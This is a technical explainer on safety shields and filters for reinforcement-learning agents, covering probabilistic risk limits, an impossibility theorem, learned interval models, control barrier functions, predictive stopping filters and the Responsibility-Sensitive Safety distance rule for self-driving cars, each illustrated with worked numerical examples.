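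*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either taking a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest available action. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield uses the second option. But a worst-case model may not show which action is safest. In B3 the wind can force a crash whatever the drone does, so all four available actions have a worst-case risk of 1, and the shield would permit them all. If the model included the 5% chance of a gust, the crash risk would be 1 in 400 for flying south or west and 1 in 20 for flying east.

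## Shields that allow a limited probability of harm

A shield that treats every possible gust as certain blocks a route even if it would end in a crash only once in 400 flights. If every course of action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no safe action is available. A *probabilistic shield* uses the likelihood of each event to block actions that would raise the probability of harm above a limit set by the designer, such as 1%.

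### The lowest achievable risk

The calculation gives each state the probability of harm if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. This number, $V_{\min}(s)$, is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state,

$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_a Q_{\min}(s,a), \qquad Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

Both $V_{\min}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are probabilities of harm, not returns. A computer initially assigns 1 to the unsafe states and 0 to the rest, then applies the equations repeatedly until the values converge.

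In the drone's grid, gusts in columns 3 and 4 can carry the drone east towards the building in B5. With a 5% chance of a gust at each step, the first pass gives B4 a risk of 5%, because a gust may come even if the drone heads south at once. The second pass gives B3 a risk of 0.25%, the 1 in 400 mentioned above, and further passes change nothing. The table shows the risk of some actions and which of them a shield would allow under three limits.

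| Cell and action | Lowest risk after the action | Limit 0 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, north | 0.24% | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| B2, east | 0.25% | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| B3, hover | 0.49% | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| A4, north | 4.75% | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| B3, east | 5% | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| A5, north | 100% | blocked | blocked | blocked |

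A limit of 0 keeps the drone out of B3 and B4, as before. A limit of 0.03 lets it into B3, and a limit of 0.05 lets it fly right next to the building. Some states have no action within the limit. In B4, for example, even the safest move has a risk of 0.05, so a shield with a limit of 0.03 needs a fallback there, usually the action with the lowest risk.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

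A drone under the 3% limit can still crash far more than 3% of the time. Suppose it enters B3 and hovers. The table gives hovering a risk of 0.49% because the calculation assumes that the drone will leave at the next step. But the shield repeats this calculation at the next step, and hovering passes again. If the drone keeps hovering, a gust will at some point carry it into B4, where even the safest move has a 5% risk of a crash. If it survives, it can fly back to B3 and hover again. A drone that keeps doing this is certain to crash eventually, even though the shield approved every move or chose the safest one available.

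The test checks only that the agent could still behave safely afterwards, so an agent can pass it at every step and still exceed the risk limit. Heck and colleagues show this with an agent that makes three moves. On each of the first two, it can choose a cautious action with no risk of harm or a bold one with a 10% risk. The third move has an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the limit is 20%. The shield allows a bold first move because following it with a cautious one gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If no harm occurs, the shield also allows a bold second move, because the risk from that point on is again 19%. An agent that makes both bold moves therefore has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

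To prevent this, a shield has to take past risks into account. In the example, it should allow the bold second move only if the first was cautious.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which no shield, even one with a perfect memory, can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with any safe policy. Their proof uses only five states: a start, two intermediate states (here called Left and Right), a safe end and a harmful end.

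From the start state, the agent moves to Left or Right with equal probability. In each, it can choose a cautious action, which leads to the safe end, or a bold one, which leads to the harmful end. The limit on the probability of harm is 50%, so a policy may choose the bold action in Left or in Right, but not in both.

Suppose a shield had both properties. A policy that is bold in both states is certain to cause harm without a shield, so the shield has to change the policy's action in at least one state, say Left. Another policy is bold in Left and cautious in Right. Its risk is exactly 50%, so the shield should leave it alone. But in Left the two policies have followed the same path and propose the same action, so the shield has to treat them alike and interferes with a safe policy. The same argument applies if the shield intervenes in Right.

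The example can be adapted to other limits, such as 10%. The start then leads straight to harm with probability 5%, to Left and Right with probability 5% each, and to the safe end otherwise. The risk is 10% for a policy that is bold in one state and 15% for a policy that is bold in both.

A limit on the probability of harm applies across everything that might have happened, so a shield that observes only what did happen has difficulty enforcing it. A limit of zero avoids this problem because any risk in Left exceeds it, whatever the policy would have done in Right.

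### Optimistic, pessimistic and incrementally built shields

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of one property. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It adds up the extra risk along the path it did take:

$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big]$$

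Here $h_k$ is the path up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability, and $d_k$ is the policy's probability distribution over actions at that step. The bracketed term is the risk of $d_k$ minus the lowest possible risk. The shield allows $d_k$ if the sum is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $\nu$ is the risk limit and $s_0$ is the starting state.

In the three-move example, the limit is 20% and the lowest possible risk is 10%, so the agent has 10 percentage points to spare. If it tosses a coin between the bold and the cautious first move, its risk is the average of 19% and 10%, or 14.5%. The incurred risk is then 4.5 points, and the shield allows the choice. An agent that always makes the bold first move uses 9 points. A bold second move would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points, for a total of 17.1, so the shield blocks it. In this example, summing the incurred risk therefore fixes the failure of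 the step-by-step test.

It does not help in the five-state example. The bold action in Left has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1, or 50 percentage points, which is exactly what the agent has to spare. The same is true in Right, so the shield allows both bold actions and harm is certain. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it keeps an unsafe one within the limit only if the agent would have acted cautiously on the other paths.

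The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other paths. In the three-move example the highest possible risk is 27.1%, and the agent must reduce this by 7.1 points before the shield allows a bold action. Tossing a coin on the first move lowers the risk by only 4.05 points, so the shield blocks it. Choosing the cautious action with certainty lowers it by 8.1 points, and the agent may then be bold on the second move. This shield keeps every policy within the limit, but it blocks the bold action in both Left and Right, even for a policy that would be bold in only one.

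A less cautious shield must allow some risks and block others. The researchers build one step by step from a log of an agent's choices. At first, the shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk. The program then goes through the log and adds each choice if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the five-state example, if the bold action in Left comes first in the log, the shield accepts it and later rejects the bold action in Right, so the order of the log affects the result. With enough data, the shield approaches one that could not allow another policy without breaking the limit.

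The log can also grow while the agent is working, as long as the program updates the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, an agent in either Left or Right could immediately get the bold action approved for that state. The policy would then take the bold action in both states, and harm would be certain.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a power management task, using three agents and three limits for each. The table shows results for the agent that ignores safety. Each cell gives the probability of harm and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The step-by-step test allows an action if it adds no more than a fixed amount to the lowest achievable risk.

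| Shield | Smaller drone task, limit 20% | Power management, limit 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% / 100% | 47.9% / 100% |
| Lowest-risk actions only | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 77.1% |
| Step-by-step test | 24.0% / 100% | 47.9% / 100% |
| Built between episodes | 16.0% / 53.8% | 1.0% / 79.0% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% / 65.6% | 1.0% / 79.2% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% / 23.9% | 0.9% / 79.4% |

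The step-by-step test made no difference in either case. In the drone task, the shield built from a log used the full 20% and allowed three times as many choices as the most cautious shield. The pessimistic shield was too cautious on these tasks, and the optimistic one was no better than the step-by-step test.

Shields built from a log depend on the agent repeating its paths. An agent that chooses actions at random rarely does, so most of its choices are new to the shield. With such an agent in the same drone task, the shield built from a log allowed 72.2% of choices, no more than the most cautious shield. The version without memory, which judges an action by the current state alone, allowed 81.2%.

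### Declaring a risk budget in advance

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield receives only the path so far and the proposed choice. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent also gives the shield a risk budget for each possible next state with every action. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget. Each budget must also be at least the lowest achievable risk in that state, which is 1 for a harmful state.

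In the three-move example, the agent starts with a budget of 20%. A bold first move has a 10% probability of harm, which uses 10 points of the budget. The other 10 points are spread over the 90% chance of survival, so the budget after survival can be at most 0.10/0.90 = 11.1%. The shield then blocks a bold second move, which requires a budget of 19%. After a cautious first move, the budget is still 20%, which is enough for a bold second move.

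In the five-state example, the agent has to commit to a split of its risk budget before it knows which state it will reach. It can assign a budget of 1 to Left and 0 to Right, for an average of 50%, and then act boldly only in Left. Any safe policy can pass the shield by declaring a suitable split. The researchers prove that, under some conditions, this shield keeps every policy within the limit and the best policy it allows earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy. This does not contradict the theorem, because the shield now receives information about the path not taken. The drawback is that the agent has to learn how to split its budget as well as how to act.

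### Estimating the probabilities from samples

All of these calculations need the transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. If a drone flies through B3 twenty times without a gust, the simplest estimate of the gust probability is zero. A shield that uses this estimate allows every action, although twenty flights without a gust are consistent, at 95% confidence, with gusts on up to 14% of steps.

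Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a range for each probability. In this *interval model*, the shield assumes the most dangerous probability in each range. If the chance of a gust lies between 3% and 8% in both windy columns, the risk in B3 is at most 0.08² = 0.64%, and the risk in B4 is at most 8%. A shield with a limit of 0.05 would now keep the drone out of B4, even if the true chance of a gust is 5%.

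The shield is reliable only if all the ranges are correct at once, so the permitted error has to be divided among them. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, each range may be wrong with a probability of only 0.005%. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard formula for such ranges, gives a margin of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.00005)}{2N}}$$

after $N$ samples of an action in a given state. This is 7.3 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.6 points for 20,000. For rare events, the *Clopper–Pearson* interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use is much narrower. If an event never occurs in 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality allows a probability of up to 7.3%, while Clopper–Pearson allows only 1.1%.

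Neither formula can show that an event is impossible, so the designer has to know in advance which transitions can occur, or the smallest probability a real transition can have. The method also needs a simulator from which the program can sample every action in every state. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. At 20,000 samples, a model with 1,000 states and four actions would need 80 million simulated steps.

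The 95% confidence covers the whole learned model. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the limit holds for every policy that follows the shield, during and after training. Otherwise, the limit is not guaranteed. With a limit of 1% on harm and 95% confidence in the model, the combined guarantee is therefore only that the probability of harm is below about 6%. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra samples. In the example with 1,000 transitions, 99.9% confidence requires about 37% more samples for the same margin.

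The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. The interval shields stayed within the limit, while shields based on simple estimates often broke it when samples were scarce. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 18%, so the theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the tests. The program could not construct an interval shield for one version of Pac-Man when it had too few samples. With enough samples, the agents earned nearly as much as under a shield that used the true probabilities.

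### Updating a shield during training

A simulator that can start in any state allows dangerous actions to be sampled without harm, but a robot that learns in the real world has to collect its data while it works. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) combine data collection with training in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe, but not the transition probabilities. The agent trains under a shield, and after every 1,000 episodes the program re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield.

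The first shield has no data, so it treats almost every action as too dangerous and mostly uses its fallback. It may then block a harmless action forever, because the agent never tries it. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and take a random action. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the five tasks, but no guarantee covers the random steps.

The shield allows an action if the agent could then get through the next 100 steps with at most a 5% risk of harm. It applies this test at each step without counting past risk. The researchers compared several ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one comes with a confidence level, 90% for the whole model, and it sometimes had too little data to be useful. The default method produces narrower probability ranges but offers no guarantee.

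With the default settings, the final policies caused no harm in a task with a choice between two roads, and caused harm in about 4% of episodes in three other tasks. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, they caused harm in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit, and the shield mostly used its fallback. Unshielded agents caused harm in 40% of episodes on the roads and 99% of episodes in a task near a gravity well. In most of the tasks, the updated shields led to about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities.

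Updating more often did not reliably help. In the aircraft task, the final rate was 12.9% with updates every 250 episodes and 7.0% with updates every 2,000. Near the gravity well, the more frequent updates did better, at 0% compared with 8.2%. One problem is that the ranges are narrowest for states the agent has visited often. A mediocre route can therefore look safer than a better one the agent has hardly tried, and the shield then keeps the agent on the mediocre route.

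A short lookahead can also miss a danger. The more rewarding road takes 100 steps and has a total risk of 40%. The agents took that road with a lookahead of up to 75 steps, but chose the safe one with a lookahead of 100. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced the rate of harm from 47% to 1.5%, but also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Giving each step a share of the risk

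*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a *recovery policy* alongside the task policy. The recovery policy learns only to minimize the probability of harm. At step $t$, the shield allows the task policy's action if the probability of harm would be below a small limit $\epsilon_t$ with the recovery policy choosing every later action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action at step $t$. The limits for all the steps add up to at most the total limit $\epsilon$, so an agent cannot repeatedly take the full permitted risk.

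The theorem for this method has a gap, however, because it allows the recovery policy to start with a risk of almost $\epsilon$, which adds to the task policy's risks. Suppose the total limit is 10%, with 1% for the first step and 9% for the second, and the only possible first move has a risk of 9%. The shield passes control to the recovery policy, which has to make the same move. The task policy may then take a risk of 8.9% on the second move, which brings the total to about 17%. The bound holds if the designer first deducts the recovery policy's starting risk from the budget.

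Dividing the allowed risk equally across steps is simple but strict, since a total limit of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves 0.001% for each step. In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli keep a running budget and deduct only the immediate risk of each action.

The method has three versions, which need different amounts of prior knowledge. One needs the exact transition probabilities and applies the limits from the first step of training. Another estimates the probabilities from the agent's own experience, and needs a number of steps $H$ within which any excessive risk would show up. Its theorem says that the number of visits to each pair of state and action must grow in proportion to

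$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the limit for a single step, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ sets the confidence. With a horizon of 10 steps, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and 100 states, the first two factors alone come to 100 million visits per pair. The confidence level applies to the check at each step, and the permitted errors add up over the run. The third version learns the risks directly without estimating any probabilities, and its guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

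In tests on small simulated tasks, the two learning versions almost always reached the required level of safety over the last 100 episodes of training, though they sometimes fell short in the larger tasks. These results give little information about violations early in training, when a learned shield is least reliable.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact-probability version of their method, RECREG, with ProbShield, an earlier shield that uses declared risk budgets. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, probably because its agent did not have to learn how to split a budget. Each method fell short of the required safety in one task. RECREG reached 95.1% in media streaming, where the requirement was 96%, and ProbShield reached 98.5% in a grid world, where the requirement was 99%. Both differences were within the margin of error.

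*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines declared budgets with a learned estimate of future cost, so its shield needs no model of the environment. The shield guarantees a limit on the average cost, not the probability of harm, and that limit loosens as the error in the learned estimate grows.

### Shields from existing records

Sometimes the agent cannot experiment and has to learn from a fixed set of records. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build an interval model from such records and use it to restrict the agent's policy. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, which states are unsafe and which the agent should reach. The shield allows an action if the agent could then, with a probability above a chosen threshold, reach a target without entering an unsafe state.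 The permitted risk was 20% in three of the test tasks and 1% in a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states.

The 90% confidence level applies to the claim that the actions the shield allows meet this test. It does not cover the risk of a whole run, because the shield again does not count risks already taken. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. When records are scarce, the ranges are so wide that this assumption may often fail, and the shield then allows the least dangerous actions it can find.

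Shielding nevertheless helped most when there were few records. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times with new data. In Pac-Man, the ten worst runs with a shield scored better on average than all the runs without one. In a task about crossing a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on few records avoided the holes but failed to reach the goal.

Galesloot and colleagues judge safety from the returns rather than by counting violations, since only unsafe states have negative rewards in these tasks. A negative return shows that a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state. A policy with a positive return may do so too, because rewards from successful runs can outweigh the penalties.

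All of these methods except PROSH rely on a list of states, at least for their guarantees. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no number of visits can cover every state. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use measurements in some states to draw conclusions about others. They assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action, so that only the weights are unknown. From the data they calculate a set of states in which the agent can remain for a given number of steps with high probability. The designer has to supply the functions and an initial safe set. The confidence level applies when the calculation is for one set fixed in advance and each step of the calculation uses separate data. The guarantee would need further proof if a program reused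 data to search for a larger set or kept updating the shield as the agent learned.

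## Safety filters for continuous motion, with driving as the example

Standard shields assume a finite number of states and actions, as Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But a car can brake at any rate up to its limit, so a *safety filter* uses formulas instead of a table. When the policy proposes an unsafe acceleration, the filter usually replaces it with the closest safe one, so the car brakes a little harder than planned instead of making an emergency stop.

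### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ turns the state into a single number, which is zero or more in the states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. For a car closing on a lorry that holds its speed, a good choice is the gap minus the distance the car needs to match the lorry's speed:

$$h = d - \frac{w^2}{2b}$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $w$ is the closing speed and $b$ is the car's deceleration under full braking, 4 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, $h$ is 47.5 when the gap is 60 metres and zero when the gap is 12.5 metres.

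A filter that never let $h$ fall would stop the car from approaching anything. Instead, the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $h$ shrinks:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The dot means rate of change, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Under this condition $h$ falls no faster than an exponential decay, which approaches zero but never crosses it. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as some available action meets the condition at every moment.

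In the example, $\dot h = -w(1 + a/b)$, where $a$ is the car's acceleration. The condition becomes $a \le b(\alpha h/w - 1)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limits are:

| Gap | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 47.5 | no restriction |
| 32.5 m | 20 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 20 m | 7.5 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

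If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the gap is 20 metres, the filter replaces it with braking at 2.5 m/s². A larger $\alpha$ would let the car come closer first and then brake harder.

With steering and several vehicles there are many such limits, and the computer looks for the action $u$ that meets them all with the smallest change:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

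If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in real time. According to *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024), the basic method has two drawbacks: it needs a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and a suitable $h$ is hard to find.

### When no action meets the condition

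The example works because $h$ already includes the braking distance, so full braking meets the condition even when $h$ is zero. The filter can fail if the designer uses the gap itself as $h$. A common version of the condition for controllers that act in discrete steps lets $h$ fall by at most a fixed share per step, such as 20%. At ten steps a second, a car closing at 10 metres per second loses 1 metre per step, so it may hold its speed until the gap is 5 metres. One step later the gap is 4 metres, and the optimisation has no solution because meeting the condition would take braking of 20 m/s², more than the car can manage. Braking could no longer prevent a crash once the gap fell below 12.5 metres, but the car could still meet the filter's condition without slowing until the gap was 5 metres.

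*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes this failure for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. It adds that no general method produces a valid barrier function for a vehicle with limited braking and steering, so engineers often use functions that nobody has proved valid.

Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as $h$, using expert demonstrations or other data. Xu and colleagues mention learned barriers that coordinate more than a thousand agents, but these barriers are unverified. Training checks the condition only at sampled states. Elsewhere, the network may give a positive value to a state with no safe action left, and the filter will treat that state as safe. To restore the guarantee, engineers must prove that every state with $h \ge 0$ is free of collisions and has an available action that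 meets the condition.

### Reachable sets

Another approach, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, computes exactly which states are already lost, meaning that the car cannot avoid a collision from them under the worst disturbances in the model. It does for continuous states what removing cells pass by pass does for the drone's grid. For the car and the lorry, the edge of the lost region is the curve $d = w^2/8$.

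A filter that uses this set has to act only at the set's edge, so it restricts the policy less than any other filter with the same guarantee. But, as with table-based shields, the calculation can be too large. Two vehicles with five variables each, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, would need a grid of $100^{10}$ points at 100 points per variable.

A shield that waits until the last moment to intervene can also make for poor driving. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such a shield may leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe set or stuck before it reaches its goal. Their own shield looks several steps ahead, but they tested it only in grid worlds.

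### Keeping a stopping plan ready

At each step, a *predictive filter* simulates the proposed action followed by a safe stop, so it doesn't have to map all the states. If the simulated stop succeeds, the car takes the action and stores the new stopping plan. Otherwise, it follows the plan it stored one step earlier. A car that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one, a property engineers call *recursive feasibility*.

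Some predictive filters search for the best plan at each step, while others always use the same manoeuvre, such as braking in lane. A fixed manoeuvre is quick to check but makes the filter more cautious, because the filter rejects situations in which only a swerve would work. The simplest version, *model predictive shielding*, also switches directly from the policy's action to full braking.

Xu and colleagues combine a stopping plan with a barrier function. Their filter simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and records the smallest clearance, $B$, during that stop. It then applies the barrier condition to $B$ instead of to the present clearance:

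$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

Full braking always satisfies this, because it continues the stop that the filter just simulated. The theorem assumes that the vehicles move as modelled, and that every vehicle runs the filter and shares its position and route without delay. The theorem also covers only the moments when the computer takes a reading. At the 50 km/h speed limit used in the tests, a car moves 1.4 metres between readings, while the required clearance between vehicles is 10 centimetres.

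The researchers tested different filters on ten deliberately unsafe policies at a simulated roundabout and a simulated intersection, in 60 one-minute runs per filter. The guarantee no longer holds when the stopping plan would violate the required clearances.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to the stopping plan, per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
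|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Best filter that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Barrier along a stop of fixed length | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the optimisation had no solution. The one-step condition caused these failures, not the use of approximate vehicle shapes. A one-step filter with exact shapes still had 0.61 collisions per kilometre, whereas a stopping-plan filter with approximate shapes had none.

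Filtering was also fast enough for dense traffic. Months earlier, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) had warned in *Beyond Safety Filtering* that it is hard to scale up when many vehicles interact, and had used the barrier condition as a training reward instead. In the later filter, each vehicle solves its own small problem, which took 8 milliseconds on average with 50 vehicles. A single calculation for all vehicles took longer than the 100 milliseconds available once there were 20.

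Xu and colleagues then replaced 1,264 vehicles recorded at a German roundabout with filtered policies. None collided, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Most of the time saved was at the entry, where 2.0% of the policies' vehicles stopped, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers'. The filter has no rule about right of way. The policies' vehicles usually entered ahead of a circulating vehicle that was more than 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers wanted a gap of 3.9 seconds. In one case the circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. This is safe only because that vehicle runs the same filter and can predict the entry. The test had no human drivers, pedestrians or cyclists, and the ride was about four times as jerky as with human drivers.

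### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars. RSS requires other road users to behave within stated limits, but not to run the same software. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and wanted a fatal accident rate of one in a billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate. Showing this by test driving would take tens of billions of miles, so they looked for rules whose consequences they could prove.

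One of the rules is not to hit anyone from behind. To turn it into a distance, they imagine that the car ahead brakes as hard as anyone expects it to. The following car notices only after a response time $\rho$ and spends that time accelerating. It then brakes at a rate it can count on. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{ahead}}}\right\}$$

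where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's acceleration during the response time, and $b_{\text{own}}$ and $b_{\text{ahead}}$ are the two braking rates.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, one behind the other, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The front car stops after 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

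| Change in the assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Own braking 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| Own braking 3 m/s², braking ahead 6 m/s² | 106 m |
| Braking ahead 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Response time 1 second | 111 m |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 139 m |

If the gap becomes too short, the car must brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder once its response time has passed, and keep doing so until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse.

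The proof does not show that the assumed numbers are right. Suppose the car keeps its 83 metres but can brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet. If the car ahead brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the follower hits the stopped car at about 16 metres per second, or 57 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the parameters can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. The car then has to know how slippery the road is and guess how well the other car's brakes work.

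Assuming the worst about everything is impractical because it reduces how much traffic a road can carry. With cars 5 metres long, gaps of 83 metres let about 1,200 cars an hour through each lane, while gaps of 139 metres let through only about 750. The researchers want regulators to set the assumed values, because these define which mistakes by others a driver must be ready for. Mobileye likewise argues that on a street lined with parked cars, a car slow enough to stop for any child who might dart out on a fast electric bike would block traffic, so society has to decide what risk is reasonable.

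Nor does RSS promise that the car will never be in an accident, only that it will not cause one.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the safe-distance proof with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. They also used the model to derive monitors, which test at run time whether the model allows the latest movement. If the car ahead slows from 30 to 29 metres per second in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 10 m/s², and a monitor that assumes braking of at most 8 m/s² will report that the proof no longer applies. This warning is useful, but the gap may already be too short by then.

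### Learned highway drivers behind a distance rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distance rule to learned driving policies. The policy chooses whether to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. A table lists which actions are permitted, depending on whether the gaps to the vehicles in front and behind, in the car's own lane and the next one, are long enough. If the policy's first choice is not permitted, other networks trained on smaller sets of actions propose alternatives.

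The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator with normal and adversarial traffic. In adversarial traffic, a vehicle in the next lane may suddenly force its way across. The figures are percentages of test episodes without a collision.

| Method | Two lanes, normal | Two lanes, adversarial | Leaving by an exit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8.6 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
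| Learning with a weighted safety cost | 96.9 | 37.9 | 64.2 |
| Rule-based driver takes over in danger | 89.1 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Best-rated action that passes a safety check | 100 | 38.0 | 66.6 |
| The same, with Yan and colleagues' description of the road | 100 | 87.5 | 85.8 |
| Yan and colleagues' full method | 100 | 92.9 | 92.7 |

Most of the improvement in adversarial two-lane traffic came from a better description of the road, including rules for vehicles that straddle two lanes. The extra networks added about 5 percentage points. A filter can react to a vehicle that cuts in only if its rules count that vehicle as in the way.

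On a road with more lanes, the full method had no collisions in normal traffic, at an average speed of 7.3 metres per second. In adversarial traffic it collided in 13.4% of episodes and averaged 6.7 metres per second. The table of permitted actions may explain these collisions. While the car keeps its lane, it may speed up beside a vehicle in the next lane, even one too close for a safe lane change, because the rule doesn't account for that vehicle swerving. And when the gaps in front and behind are both too short and a lane change is unsafe, the table makes the car hold its speed. Under RSS the car would brake, because RSS never requires a car to make room for the one behind. Each neighbouring vehicle only places an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so keeping to the lowest limit satisfies them all.

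The filter also affects how often the car takes its intended exit. In normal traffic, the car did so in 80% of attempts with the full method, 50% with the next best method, and 0.1% when a rule-based driver took over in dangerous situations.

The researchers capped the car at 10 metres per second, a low speed for a highway, where its braking distance is a ninth of that at 30. The other vehicles started at 5 to 6 metres per second. The program also read every vehicle's true position from the simulator. The car had no collisions in 1,000 episodes of normal multi-lane traffic, but each episode lasted at most 40 seconds, so by the rule of three this record is compatible with about one collision every 100 kilometres.

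### What driving companies disclose

Mobileye states that it bases its driving policy on RSS, with "reasonable worst-case assumptions" about other road users. The company also uses learned components, and describes combining end-to-end neural networks, which go directly from sensor data to driving decisions, with purpose-built models. A blog summary on its *Physical AI* page describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting.

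A safety rule built into a planner is not necessarily an independent check on it. If both use the same list of detected objects and a lorry is missing from that list, the planner ignores the lorry and the distance formula is never applied to it. Mobileye addresses this with independent sensing systems that run in parallel and check one another, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

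According to the 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, if two systems each miss a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, and their errors are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. Engineers can measure each system's own failure rate with recorded data, and the researchers expected about 100,000 hours to be enough. Fog or low sun that affects both systems would make joint failures far more common than this calculation suggests.

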